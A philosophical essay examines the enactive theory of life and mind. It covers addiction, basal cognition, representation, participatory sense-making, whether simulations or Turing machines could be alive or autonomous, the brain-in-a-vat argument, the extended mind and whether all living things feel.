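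The enactive account treats addiction as an extreme case, in which one habit dominates a person's web of habits and also alters the body's chemistry. This explains some behaviour that looks senseless if addiction is only an urge. For example, patients who sincerely want to stop using a drug sometimes smuggle it into treatment because, on this account, they are defending a way of life that the treatment threatens. The account also implies that changing someone's surroundings should weaken an addiction, because the surroundings help sustain it. The sociologist Lee Robins found something like this among American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about 12% of them relapsed within three years of coming home.

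Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese's evidence from treatment is weaker. In one study of smokers who took psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, along with psychological therapy, 67% were not smoking a year later. They suggest that psychedelics disrupt the web of habits and let it settle into a better arrangement. But the study had only 15 participants and no comparison group, and even a large effect would not show that the drug worked in this way.

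A simpler explanation of why addiction can defeat the need to eat is that drugs act directly on the brain's reward system. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press either a lever for food or a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose the stimulation and starved. An enactivist can call the lever-pressing a habit, but the electrode seems to have sustained it, and the rats had no rich way of life to preserve. Addiction shows that an animal can pursue something even when doing so kills it, but not that what it pursues is the continuation of a habit.

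### Do these norms still depend on metabolism?

Di Paolo wrote in 2005 that habits operate within the limits of metabolic viability but are "underdetermined by it". A cellist has to eat to keep playing, for example, but she can stay alive whether she plays in tune, plays out of tune or takes up the trumpet. Her standard of good intonation therefore has to come from her training and from other musicians.

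All sides agree that human habits need living bodies, but they dispute whether a self-sustaining organisation outside metabolism would have norms even if nothing in it were alive. Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, thinks it could. He holds that everything alive is cognitive in a basic sense, but that the enactive definitions of agency and sense-making don't mention life, so a cognitive agent need not be a biological individual. If he is right, the enactive account supports the claim that life is sufficient for mind, but its proponents would have to give up the claim that life is necessary.

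Skills that last without practice count against giving habits that much independence. A woman who hasn't ridden a bicycle for ten years can usually get on one and ride, because her neurons have continually rebuilt the connections the skill depends on. The skill therefore relied on metabolism to persist and wasn't precarious in the way a cell's processes are. Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy can point instead to the whole web of habits. A person with advanced dementia may lose nearly all the habits that made up her life while her body carries on. That the web can end before the body does is a good reason to treat it as something more than metabolism, but not to think it could exist without metabolism.

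### Is this cognition?

Varela expected readers to object to calling a cell cognitive. He defended the word by arguing that intentionality, the directedness of mental states at things, begins in nature with a cell's relation to its world. Several people sympathetic to his biology thought he had drawn this conclusion too quickly.

Michel Bitbol and Luisi concluded in 2004 that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, because life also requires cognition. They compared a bacterium with a vesicle of the kind Luisi's group had made, using Piaget's distinction between assimilation, in which an organism takes in what it can already use, and accommodation, in which it changes to deal with something new. For a cell, the lowest form of cognition is metabolism itself, and a higher form is a change in metabolism when the cell meets an unfamiliar molecule. They judged that the vesicle's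 production of its own membrane falls short of even the lowest form.

In the same year, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart defined a system as cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger specific actions that satisfy a condition of viability. On this definition, a system can be autopoietic or cognitive without being both. They proposed that a system that is both is alive. Their definition is clearer than Varela's, but it is broad. A thermostat has an input that triggers an action, so only the viability condition excludes it.

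These arguments are persuasive against the old view that living is the same as knowing, and adaptivity was partly a response to the same problem. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Huffermann follows the philosopher Pamela Lyon in calling the sensing and responding of single cells "basal cognition", and admits that others would call it "proto-cognitive". The label matters when someone uses it to suggest that explaining bacteria already explains most of thought.

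### Things that aren't there

In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that an animal may need no inner model to follow a wall or catch a ball, because the wall and the ball are there to guide it. But they thought some tasks were "representation-hungry". A person planning next summer's holiday has to take account of a place she can't see and a week that hasn't happened. Other such tasks involve things that are present but have no physical feature in common, as when someone picks out all the valuable objects in a room, though a stamp and a violin affect the senses quite differently. In both cases, it seems that something inside the person must stand in for what the senses don't supply.

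Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld replied in 2018 that planning consists of being ready to act on many possibilities at once, some of them far off. The holidaymaker has a half-packed suitcase, a calendar and a habit of checking train times, and these connect what she does now to her trip in August. This is a reasonable description of how people plan, and it reduces what the brain has to do alone. But it doesn't explain what makes her present state a readiness for August in Lisbon when both are absent.

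Scrub jays make the problem harder, since they have neither calendars nor language. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let these birds bury peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. The jays prefer worms but had learned that worms rot. When they returned after 4 hours, they searched mostly where they had buried worms. After 124 hours they searched mostly for peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food and changed the sand, so smell could not guide the birds. Something in each bird must have varied with what it had buried, where and how long ago, and must have guided its search. This does what Clark and Toribio thought required representations, though an enactivist may decline to call it one.

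### From responses to claims

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a different objection. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they accept that basic minds work without representations, but they think Varela's followers describe those minds in terms that assume too much. Varela wrote that a cell interprets what it encounters. An interpretation can be correct or incorrect, so it has content, meaning that it presents things as being a certain way. Hutto and Myin argue that nothing in a cell provides such content. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but they don't present the tree as being any particular age, so they cannot be false.

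On Hutto and Myin's view, a frog that snaps at a fly is directed at flies because evolution shaped the response. The frog can fail to catch one, but it has no thought that could be true or false. They think such thoughts begin with shared practices in which people make claims and hold one another to public standards. They therefore have to explain how creatures without such thoughts could have started or learned these practices. To correct a child who says "milk" when the jug is full of water, a parent has to take the child to be saying something about what is in the jug. Parents who already have language can do this easily, but it would have been much harder for the first people to use language.

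Enactivists of Varela's school reply that the gap is smaller than it looks, because much happens between people before anyone makes a claim. In 2007, Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced the term "participatory sense-making" for cases in which people's coordination changes how each of them makes sense of a situation. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both to the other. The encounter keeps itself going for a moment, even though both want to get past. De Jaegher and Di Paolo treat such an interaction as briefly autonomous in its own right, while the people remain autonomous too.

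Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and Stewart tested how much an interaction can do by itself. Pairs of blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a line and felt a tap whenever it touched the other person's cursor, a fixed object or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a set distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. About 66% of clicks were on the other person, 23% on the lure and 11% on the fixed object.

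The participants did this without being able to tell the other person from the lure. About 52% of contacts were with the other person and only 15% with the lure, but for each contact, people clicked on the lure at least as readily. They met each other more often because both of them turned back when they felt a tap, which kept them together, whereas a lure does not turn back. The pair solved a problem that neither member could solve alone. The result is striking, but the participants already knew what a person was and had been told to look for one, so it does not show how anyone comes to understand other people.

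Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, apply the idea to young children. Most theories hold that cooperating requires each partner to work out what the other intends. Experimenters who accept this tend to set tasks with a definite goal, such as having two children pull the handles of a box to start a musical toy. Children of 19 months managed it mostly by coincidence, and older ones did better. Fantasia and her colleagues object that such tests detect the finished ability but miss how it develops. People on a crowded bus shift to make room for a newcomer without first agreeing on a plan. Vasudevi Reddy and colleagues found that babies of two to four months adjust their bodies as an adult reaches to pick them up. These babies already do their part in being picked up, though they probably haven't worked out the adult's intentions.

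The fullest attempt to get from there to speech is *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), by Di Paolo, Elena Clare Cuffari and De Jaegher. It starts from acts that need two people. I cannot give you a cup unless you take it, so my holding it out is only part of an act, which you can complete, refuse or misunderstand. Partners then develop ways of regulating these acts, such as a look or a sound that invites the other to respond. In conversation they take turns producing and interpreting such signals. Eventually people can repeat what others have said, answer it, and address themselves in the same way, so a child's private thinking grows out of talk with others.

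Sepúlveda-Pedro (2020), in *Levels and Norm-Development*, argues that enactivists neglect how much is already in place before any particular encounter. An apprentice tailor learns to feel that a sleeve hangs badly, but the trade had standards for sleeves before the apprentice arrived. Sepúlveda-Pedro proposes that people always develop new norms from older ones already in their surroundings. This improves the account of how a child learns a language from adults, but it doesn't help explain how language began, when there were no established norms of speech to learn.

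*Linguistic Bodies* is most convincing about requests, offers and refusals, whose success or failure two people can settle between them on the spot. A statement, however, can be false even when the conversation goes well. If a man says there is no milk at home, his listener may accept it although there is a full bottle in the fridge. To explain why he is wrong, enactivists need a standard that doesn't reduce to how the exchange went. That standard might be what the two would find if they went and looked. But neither this book nor the work on participatory sense-making explains in comparable detail how a practice of offering and taking develops into one of saying, truly or falsely, that something is missing.

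## What physically realises a mind on this account

It is hard to tell what enactivists think a mind has to be made of, because they find autonomy in a cell, a web of habits and a conversation, which have very little material in common. Varela wanted to describe the living organisation "without essential reference to the material components", so that the description would also cover life in other solar systems and life that people might one day make. Although this resembles functionalism, on which anything that plays the right causal role can realise a mind, he predicted in the same article that every functionalist approach would fail. He also denied that there can be a disembodied theory of life, and wrote that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution".

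### Organisation and material

Part of the conflict is verbal, because Varela used "functionalism" for a research strategy of copying some property of living things in an artificial system and taking the result as a sign of progress. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low behaves a bit like a hungry animal, but it doesn't make its own parts. Varela could object to this strategy and still accept what philosophers call functionalism, as long as the causal role includes producing the things that fill it. He was equally opposed to explaining life or mind by one particular kind of physics, as Roger Penrose tries to do for consciousness with quantum mechanics.

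Varela could still have meant several things. Christopher Langton, who founded artificial life as a field, thought that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself, so a process inside a computer could be alive. If organisation alone matters, Langton may be right. A system with the whole organisation of a living thing but no norms of its own would be a counterexample to the view that organisation is enough. A colony of steel robots that rebuild one another might be such a system, because nothing in it is precarious.

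Bich and Arnellos interpret the theory more strictly. They accept that different components could carry the same organisation, "yet not any components". Maturana and Varela once called materials irrelevant, but on this reading they meant only the properties that play no part in how the system works. For example, *E. coli* grows well on glucose made with carbon-13, because the slightly heavier carbon makes almost no difference to which reactions happen. But a lipid's tendency to avoid water makes a membrane possible. Bich and Arnellos therefore insist on components that behave as molecules do. The requirement is plausible but hard to refute, because if someone built a living thing out of something else, Bich and Arnellos could say that its parts behaved like molecules in the relevant respects.

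Some biological naturalists about consciousness come close to holding that the living material matters in itself. Evidence against that view would be easier to find. In 2011 Philippe Marlière and colleagues bred *E. coli* that used chlorouracil, a chemical toxic to ordinary bacteria, in place of most of the thymine in their DNA. The bacteria kept growing and dividing. This is a small change, but anyone who thinks carbon chemistry is special has to explain which parts of it matter and why. Someone who answers that they matter because of what they do in the cell holds a view not very different from Bich and Arnellos's.

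Bich and Arnellos's reading fits Varela's text best. On this reading, the enactive account is functionalist in the broad sense, because it defines life by relations that more than one material could satisfy. Enactivists then disagree with ordinary functionalists about what those relations are and whether a computer can satisfy them by running a program.

### A cell in a computer

Suppose that a program tracks every molecule in an *E. coli* cell. When the simulated cell splits glucose, some numbers in the computer's memory go down and others go up. The computer runs on electricity, none of which comes from the simulated cell's energy. The chips are unharmed if the simulated membrane bursts, and the simulation stops if someone cuts the power, however much glucose the simulated cell has.

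So the program represents a loop of production without carrying it out. A real bacterium's enzymes would drift away without its membrane, but the memory locations that represent them stay in place whatever happens to the simulated membrane. The program's parts do not depend on the process they represent. This is a better reason to deny that the program is alive than the usual complaint that a simulation copies only outward behaviour, since a program this detailed also copies much of the cell's inner causal structure.

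Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, apply the distinction to consciousness. They repeat the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and argue that consciousness needs a physical process organised by metabolism, and that running a program does not by itself provide one. They don't rule out artificial consciousness in a machine with suitable physical dynamics.

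For some things, a simulation is as good as the original. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a game of chess on a screen is a game of chess. Whether a simulated mind would be a mind therefore depends on whether thinking is more like adding or more like digesting. Enactivists say it is more like digesting, because they think mind grows out of self-production. Pointing out that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet cannot support that claim, since the comparison only works if minds are already taken to be like weather.

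A system can be computable without being a computer, though the two are easily confused. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) uses the example of the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A program can calculate what the governor will do, even though the governor computes nothing as it spins. Similarly, a program might predict everything a bacterium does even if the bacterium computes nothing.

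### Rosen's argument about computability

In *Life Itself* (1991), Robert Rosen argued that no computer could fully simulate a system with the closure of a living thing, let alone be one. He described this closure in his (M,R) systems, whose metabolic, repair and replacement functions produce one another in a loop. He called such a system closed to efficient causation, using Aristotle's term for whatever brings a change about.

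Rosen counted a function as simulable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could take any suitable input and stop after finitely many steps with the right answer. In outline, he argued that a machine's functions come from simpler parts that can be specified separately. In a living thing's closed loop, each function depends on the others, so there is no independent part to start from. He concluded that a living thing must have at least one model that no Turing machine can simulate.

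A very small example suggests that the loop itself is not the obstacle. Let raw materials and products each be 0 or 1. Metabolism can be either *keep*, which leaves the number alone, or *swap*, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. There are two possible repair functions:

| Product | Φ₁ makes | Φ₂ makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *keep* | *swap* |
| 1 | *swap* | *keep* |

The system starts with raw material 0, metabolism *swap* and repair function Φ₁. *Swap* turns 0 into 1, and Φ₁ uses the 1 to make *swap* again. The system must then replace Φ₁. Only Φ₁ makes *swap* from 1, so the product and the metabolism together determine that Φ₁ is the repair function to make. The loop therefore produces both of its functions.

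The published counterexamples are more general. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what Turing machines can and in which functions can act on other functions and on themselves. *Closing the Loop* (2024) describes another approach, which uses simple machines that have memories and pass messages to one another. *Integral Biomathics* also reports that Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho analysed Rosen's central proof and concluded that it was wrong. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied in 2007 that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism.

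A defender of Rosen could object that *Swap* in the small example is a mark on paper and makes nothing, so the real efficient cause is the person with the pencil, who is outside the loop. This is correct, but it shows only that the paper doesn't carry out the process, not that the process is impossible to calculate. Rosen's claim seems true if it is about carrying out closure, but then it adds little to the point about simulated cells. If it is about calculation, the counterexamples seem to refute it.

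Even the closure in Rosen's model is partly an assumption. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that Rosen was wrong to think the replacement function follows from the rest of the system's design, and that one should postulate it instead. In the small example, if there were also a repair function that always made *swap*, the product 1 would no longer determine which repair function to make, and the loop would not close.

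Some writers extend Rosen's conclusion to autopoiesis by classing self-producing systems as (M,R) systems. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) uses this to explain why computer models of autopoiesis had failed to achieve closure, but concedes that the result is hard to prove from the theory of autopoiesis alone. A simpler explanation for the 1974 model's failure is that it had no rule for making its catalyst, whereas von Kamp's later program had one.

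Varela himself illustrated autonomy with Bittorio, a program in *The Embodied Mind* that simulates a ring of simple cells. The ring changes its pattern in response to some sequences of disturbances and not others. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite it as evidence that autonomy of this general kind is computable, though they suspect that some physical processes, such as radioactive decay, are not computable. But if the obstacle is that decay is unpredictable, the same obstacle applies to a lump of uranium, so it cannot be what makes a living cell special.

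### Can a computer be autonomous?

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a physical Turing machine can meet the requirements Thompson uses to distinguish nervous systems from ordinary machines. They use a non-representational account of computation, which avoids one standard enactivist objection.

Thompson's first requirement is a closed loop, like the one between an animal's sensing and moving. A thermostat has such a loop when its sensor and radiator are in the same house. The sensor affects the radiator, and the air the radiator warms acts on the sensor, so the loop closes through the room. If the radiator is in another house, the sensor still affects it, but it doesn't affect the sensor.

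A Turing machine has a head that reads symbols on a tape, writes new ones and moves along the tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so the psychologist Andrew Wells proposed treating the tape as the machine's environment, like the person's paper. What the head writes affects what it reads later, so the head and tape form a closed loop. The loop would be open if the head read from one tape and wrote on another.

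Thompson also requires a system to determine its own responses instead of following outside instructions. But a 0 on the tape doesn't instruct the machine to do anything in particular. One machine may replace it with a 1 and move up, while another leaves it alone and moves down. The machine's structure determines what it does, which is all that Maturana required.

This is a good argument against defining autonomy by feedback and structural determinism, but it does not show that a Turing machine is autonomous in the full enactive sense, because the head and the tape influence each other without keeping each other in existence. Villalobos and Dewhurst know that enactivists also require precariousness, so they imagine a mobile Turing machine that computes where to find the chemical energy it runs on. If it stopped computing, it would run out of the energy it needs to compute. They claim only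 that this machine would be precarious to some degree, or something close to it.

When this machine runs out of fuel, though, its wheels and circuits remain, and somebody can refuel it a year later. That would rule it out as autonomous if autonomy required a system to produce its own parts. But enactivists also count nervous systems and webs of habits as autonomous, and habits don't make neurons, so they can't reject the machine just because computing doesn't make circuits. They could correctly reply that habits occur in a body that does produce itself, but then the autonomy of habits depends on life after all.

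Among other critics, Casper and Artese (2020), in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, allow that combining the two approaches may be possible in principle but consider it problematic at best. Bishop and Nasuto object that the physical facts alone don't determine what a machine computes, because someone has to choose which of its states count as which symbols. In an ordinary computer, for example, engineers decide which voltages count as 1. This is a serious objection to the idea that computing is enough for a mind. It is a weaker objection to Villalobos and Dewhurst, whose argument needs only the machine's physical loop, which would exist whatever the engineers called the voltages.

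### Causes and parts

Even if minds as we know them need living bodies, the body might be only a cause of the mind and not a part of it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse many theories of embodied and extended mind of confusing causes with parts. In a thermostat, the metal strip bends because the air warms it, but the air doesn't bend. A process can depend on something, even constantly, without that thing being part of the process. The same objection can be made to Villalobos and Dewhurst's description of the room's air as part of the thermostat's circuit.

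The philosopher Ned Block argues against enactivists that conscious experience depends causally on the body and its surroundings, but that brain activity directly determines what the experience is.

People who cannot move provide evidence for this view. A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone awake but "locked in", able to move little except the eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking. In 2022 researchers described a man with motor neurone disease who had lost even his eye movements. He spelled out sentences by changing the firing of neurons that implanted electrodes recorded. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, and reported that he had been fully conscious throughout.

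These cases are strong evidence against the idea that experience consists in what the body is doing at the time, but weaker evidence against enactivist views that emphasise the whole living body. Smith's heart was still beating, and his brain was still receiving signals from his organs and helping to regulate them. All three men had also spent decades moving before they were paralysed, so the cases don't show that someone could develop a mind without ever moving.

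In *The Enactivist Revolution*, Aizawa suggests that the two sides may disagree partly because they use "cognition" differently. Maturana uses it for the behaviour by which an organism maintains itself, while most cognitive scientists use it for something that helps to produce behaviour. If cognition is behaviour, the body is obviously part of it. But this follows from the definition and doesn't show whether the body is part of a pain or a memory.

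### What a working vat would need

Locked-in patients still have bodies, so philosophers often imagine a brain without one. In their thought experiment, surgeons put the brain in a vat of nutrients and connect its nerves to a computer, which sends it exactly the signals it used to get. Many people find it obvious that the brain's owner would notice no difference. If so, the brain seems to be enough for experience. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) reply that people find it obvious the owner would notice nothing only because they have not thought about what the vat would have to do.

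A vat would first have to keep the brain alive. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. When neurons in one region become more active, the blood vessels nearby bring them more blood. The brain also raises the level of glucose in the blood by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline. The brain's needs change from moment to moment with its activity, so the vat would have to respond to the brain as well as supply it.

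Cosmelli and Thompson then discuss the sense of self, which the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp trace to brain systems that monitor and regulate the body. If Damasio and Panksepp are right, the vat would also have to give those systems something to regulate.

Finally, the computer would have to supply the right sensations. When you look around a room, each eye movement changes the signals in about a million fibres of each optic nerve, and the computer would have to match these signals to every movement the brain ordered. The rest of the body also does some of the work people attribute to the brain. For instance, the feeding muscles of the sea slug *Aplysia* respond slowly and in ways that depend on their recent activity, so the nervous system doesn't fully control them.

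Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would have to be a substitute body that regulates the brain and is regulated by it. It would need to control the flow of matter and energy through itself, and sense and act in the outside world. They propose as a default hypothesis that a whole living system of this kind realises consciousness.

A 2019 experiment at Yale gives some support to the first part of this. Researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pigs' brains four hours after slaughter. Their device pumped a blood substitute in pulses like a heartbeat, and oxygenated, filtered and warmed it, so it had rough counterparts of a heart, lungs and kidneys. It still relied on the brain's own blood vessels. The brains showed no sign of the organised activity that goes with consciousness, and the blood substitute contained drugs that suppress nerve signals. A conscious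 brain would presumably need a good deal more support.

Cosmelli and Thompson are probably right about what the vat would need, but Block can accept all of it and still say that the substitute body is an elaborate life-support system. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that the brain and the body regulate each other so closely that nobody can separate them. But mutual regulation isn't enough to make one thing part of another. For example, a power station adjusts its output as people switch on their televisions, and the televisions depend on that output, yet the station is not part of the picture on the screen.

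Cosmelli and Thompson distinguish the total realiser of consciousness, everything that together suffices for it given suitable background conditions, from the core realiser, the part that makes one conscious state differ from another. They say that if we could switch experience on and off by changing neurons alone, we would probably conclude that the core realiser was neural. They doubt this is possible, because any change in the neurons also changes blood flow and much else.

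Local blood flow changes too slowly to be part of what makes a person see a flash. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain can make someone see a flash almost at once, whereas the local blood flow takes a second or two to start rising and several seconds to peak. Andy Clark has argued more generally that much of the body may be too slow to take part in the processes that make up experience, even if it affects them. This slowness is a good reason to think that the core realiser of seeing a flash is neural. It is a less persuasive reason in the case of moods and hunger, which change slowly and involve hormones.

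Another enactive argument is that nobody has a clear rule for separating what causes consciousness from what constitutes it. This seems correct, but it counts against both sides. Without such a rule, we can't assume that the brain is enough or conclude that the body is part of the mind. Philosophers have often treated the brain in a vat as evidence that bodies are dispensable. The vat argument makes that unsafe, but it doesn't establish the enactive alternative.

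The claim that the substitute body would have to act in the real world has less support than the rest. A computer could in principle let the brain control a simulated body in a simulated room, so that the loop between moving and sensing ran through the computer instead of the real world. Cosmelli and Thompson find it hard to imagine how anyone could do this, but the difficulty of the calculation doesn't make it impossible.

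### Otto's notebook

If the body can be part of the mind, perhaps tools can be too. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. The argument relies on functionalism, because it treats the notebook's role as more important than what or where it is.

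The philosopher Michael Wheeler has argued that enactivists cannot accept the extended mind, even though they, like its defenders, deny that the mind is only in the head. If a cognitive system is a living system, and a living system produces its own boundary, then the cognitive system ends at that boundary. Otto's notebook is outside his skin, and his body doesn't produce it. Wheeler thinks that anyone who wants extended minds should therefore choose functionalism.

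Di Paolo replied in *Extended Life* (2009) that Wheeler is wrong to give cognition a location at all. On the enactive account, cognition is an organism's regulation of its relation to its surroundings. A relation between two things need not be inside either of them, just as trade between France and Spain is not inside France.

Di Paolo also argued that life itself can depend on structures beyond the body. Some insects carry a bubble of air underwater. As the insect uses up the oxygen, more diffuses into the bubble from the water, so the bubble works as a gill and lets the insect stay under longer than the original air would last. The insect keeps itself alive by arranging air and water that it doesn't produce.

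With this reply, enactivists don't have to say that the mind stops at the skin, but the reply doesn't support the extended mind thesis either. If cognition has no location, it can't extend from the head into a notebook. The bubble example also shows only that an organism can use its surroundings, not that they become part of it.

Thompson and Mog Stapleton, also writing in 2009, offered a test for when a tool becomes part of a person's cognitive system. The person has to use it without attending to it, as they do their own body, while making sense of something else. A cane passes because a practised blind walker feels the kerb at its end and not the handle in their palm. Otto's notebook probably fails, since he has to find the page and read it. Functionalists will object that how a tool feels to its user is a separate question from whether it functions as memory. Still, the test is a reasonable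 way for an enactivist to distinguish a cane from a lamp post that the walker bumps into.

Wheeler's premise about the boundary also fits cells better than animals. An animal's cognitive identity, as Varela called it, has no membrane around it, so a cane could take part in it. But that identity still depends on a living body, which does not include the cane.

Another option is to describe the whole activity as a computation. Kersten, Dewhurst and Deane, in *Resolving Two Tensions in 4E Cognition Using Wide Computationalism*, propose that some computations run through the brain, the body and the surroundings together. When someone multiplies two large numbers on paper, for instance, the written digits hold results that the person would otherwise have to remember. Otto's notebook would count as part of a cognitive system in the same way, because the proposal drops the condition that such a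 system must belong to something that keeps itself going. An enactivist could accept this as a description of how Otto finds the address, and add that only Otto, not the notebook, has any reason to go to the museum.

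## Whether living beings feel

Otto has a reason to go to the museum because some things matter to him, and presumably he also enjoys the paintings. Enactivists think that things matter to a bacterium too, but it is a further question whether a bacterium enjoys or suffers anything. Writers on life and mind often run three claims together here:

- Organisms respond differently to what helps them and what harms them.
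- Some things are good or bad for organisms.
- Organisms feel some things as pleasant or unpleasant.

A woman with a complete spinal injury has no feeling in her feet, but her leg may still jerk away if a nurse pricks one. The prick does her some harm and her body responds, but she doesn't feel it. Carbon monoxide can kill a sleeping man without waking him, so something can be bad for a person who neither feels it nor responds to it. Adler's mutant *E. coli* respond to galactose even though it does them no good.

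Enactivists define sense-making as response combined with value. Sentience is the capacity to feel, so anyone who thinks all sense-making is sentient has to explain why sense-making always involves feeling.

### From value to feeling

Hans Jonas thought that metabolism has an inward side and involves an "absolute interest of the organism in its own being and continuation". Thompson (2022) observes in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* that Jonas linked value with feeling but never said why an organism couldn't have needs, and meet them, without feeling anything. Weber and Varela didn't explain this either. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, Varela had said that an amoeba shows likes and dislikes, and in that sense is sentient, but has "no consciousness of pain or pleasure".

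Thompson sets out how an enactivist might argue for biopsychism, the view that every organism feels:

1. An autonomous system that is also adaptive makes sense of its surroundings, because it responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. A living cell is the simplest system of this kind made of molecules.
3. Sense-making involves motivation, which means feeling drawn or repelled, and the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that go with it.
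4. So nothing can make sense of its surroundings without motivation and feeling.
5. So every living thing feels.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. Defining sense-making so that it requires feeling would make premise 3 true, but it would also make premise 1 doubtful, because a cell could then regulate itself perfectly well without making sense of anything.

The other way to defend premise 3 is to say that feeling best explains what cells do. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška argue that without feeling, the earliest cells could have had only fixed reflexes and would not have coped with changing surroundings. But Egbert's simulated bacteria moved away from a poison they had never met, and reaction rates and a rule about tumbling fully explained this behaviour. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics stop some single-celled organisms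 from responding. Their critics answer that anaesthetics interfere with many processes, so a cell that stops responding has not necessarily stopped feeling. Thompson concedes that sense-making doesn't entail feeling, and that nobody has shown that feeling is needed to explain sense-making.

He adds that premise 1 covers too much. Enactivists also regard immune systems and insect colonies as candidates for autonomy, and few people think that an immune system has feelings. Biopsychists also have to explain what happens to the feelings of single cells when trillions of cells make up a person. Reber and Baluška think the cells go on feeling and that the person notices only the combined result. Thompson compares this with Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of each wave. But Leibniz's example has only one listener, so it doesn't explain how separate feelers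 could combine into one.

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson also used Jonas's principle that "life can be known only by life". Our own experience of being alive includes feeling, so perhaps we are entitled to attribute feeling to everything we recognise as living. Thompson accepts that this goes beyond scientific argument and doesn't settle whether a bacterium feels. A simpler problem is that what we use to recognise something may be absent from the thing itself. For example, we need eyes to see a stone, which has none.

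### The case for animals only

*Mind in Life* tentatively limited feeling to animals with nervous systems, but Thompson no longer finds his reasons compelling. One of them was that a creature can feel something only if it can form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with knowing that one has it.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a more detailed case in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They propose that a creature could have one ability, unlimited associative learning, only if it were conscious. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of colour and smell predicts food, even if the food arrives after a delay. It can then use that combination to learn about something else, and revise what it has learned if the food turns out to be bad. Ginsburg and Jablonka find such learning in most vertebrates, in some arthropods such as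 honeybees, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They think sea slugs and nematode worms lack it.

They don't claim that a creature without this ability feels nothing, so their marker can't exclude bacteria. The marker is also hard to check, because to find out whether the ability goes with feeling, we would already have to know which animals feel, and that is what we needed the marker for. Thompson, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, thinks every theory of consciousness is circular in this way.

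The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in a 2020 book that, for bacteria, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that he has no trouble seeing feeling in bacteria, and that Lynn Margulis's films of microbes changed how he saw life. He concludes that neither side has a decisive argument.

The evidence is not equal for and against biopsychism, the view that all living beings feel. Our knowledge of the physical basis of feeling comes mainly from people and other animals, and it concerns brains. When a patient is under anaesthetic, her cells go on repairing themselves and regulating their chemistry, while her brain activity changes greatly and she feels nothing. Thompson warns against reasoning from unconscious processes in people to bacteria, which live quite differently. The warning is fair, and the patient's cells might in principle have feelings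 she knows nothing about, but it gives no positive reason to think that they do. Thompson suggests that biopsychists could gain support if their assumption led to new models and experiments. That would be a reasonable test, though he doesn't describe any that have come from it so far.

### Neurophenomenology

In 1995 David Chalmers used the name "the hard problem" for the question of why any physical process should come with experience at all. Varela responded in 1996 with neurophenomenology, a research method meant to study experience without first settling how matter produces it.

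Most experiments on the brain treat a participant's experience as something to control or average out. Varela proposed training participants to describe their experience. They would set aside their theories about what they ought to be experiencing, attend to how things appeared to them, and look for features that recurred and that other people could confirm. Researchers would use these descriptions to find patterns in brain activity, then use the patterns to ask the participants better questions. Varela expected mathematical models of how brain activity changes over time to connect it to the descriptions.

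In 2002 Antoine Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela published a test of the method. Four people learned to see a three-dimensional shape in a pattern of dots, as in a "Magic Eye" picture. During training they developed their own categories for how ready they had felt just before the shape appeared. In each trial they held their eyes in position for seven seconds in front of dots that contained no shape. The dots then changed, and they pressed a button as soon as they saw the whole shape. Afterwards they briefly described what the trial had been like. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity throughout the trial.

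The experimenters sorted the trials by these descriptions. In some, people had felt steadily ready. In others, they had been trying to concentrate but were tired or slightly distracted, or had been in the middle of a thought when the shape appeared. When people said they had been ready, fast rhythms at the front of the head had usually synchronised before the shape appeared, but there was no such stable pattern when they said they had been unprepared. Reaction times differed too, with one participant taking about 300 milliseconds when ready and about 600 when not. The patterns varied from person to person but were fairly stable in the same person across recordings.

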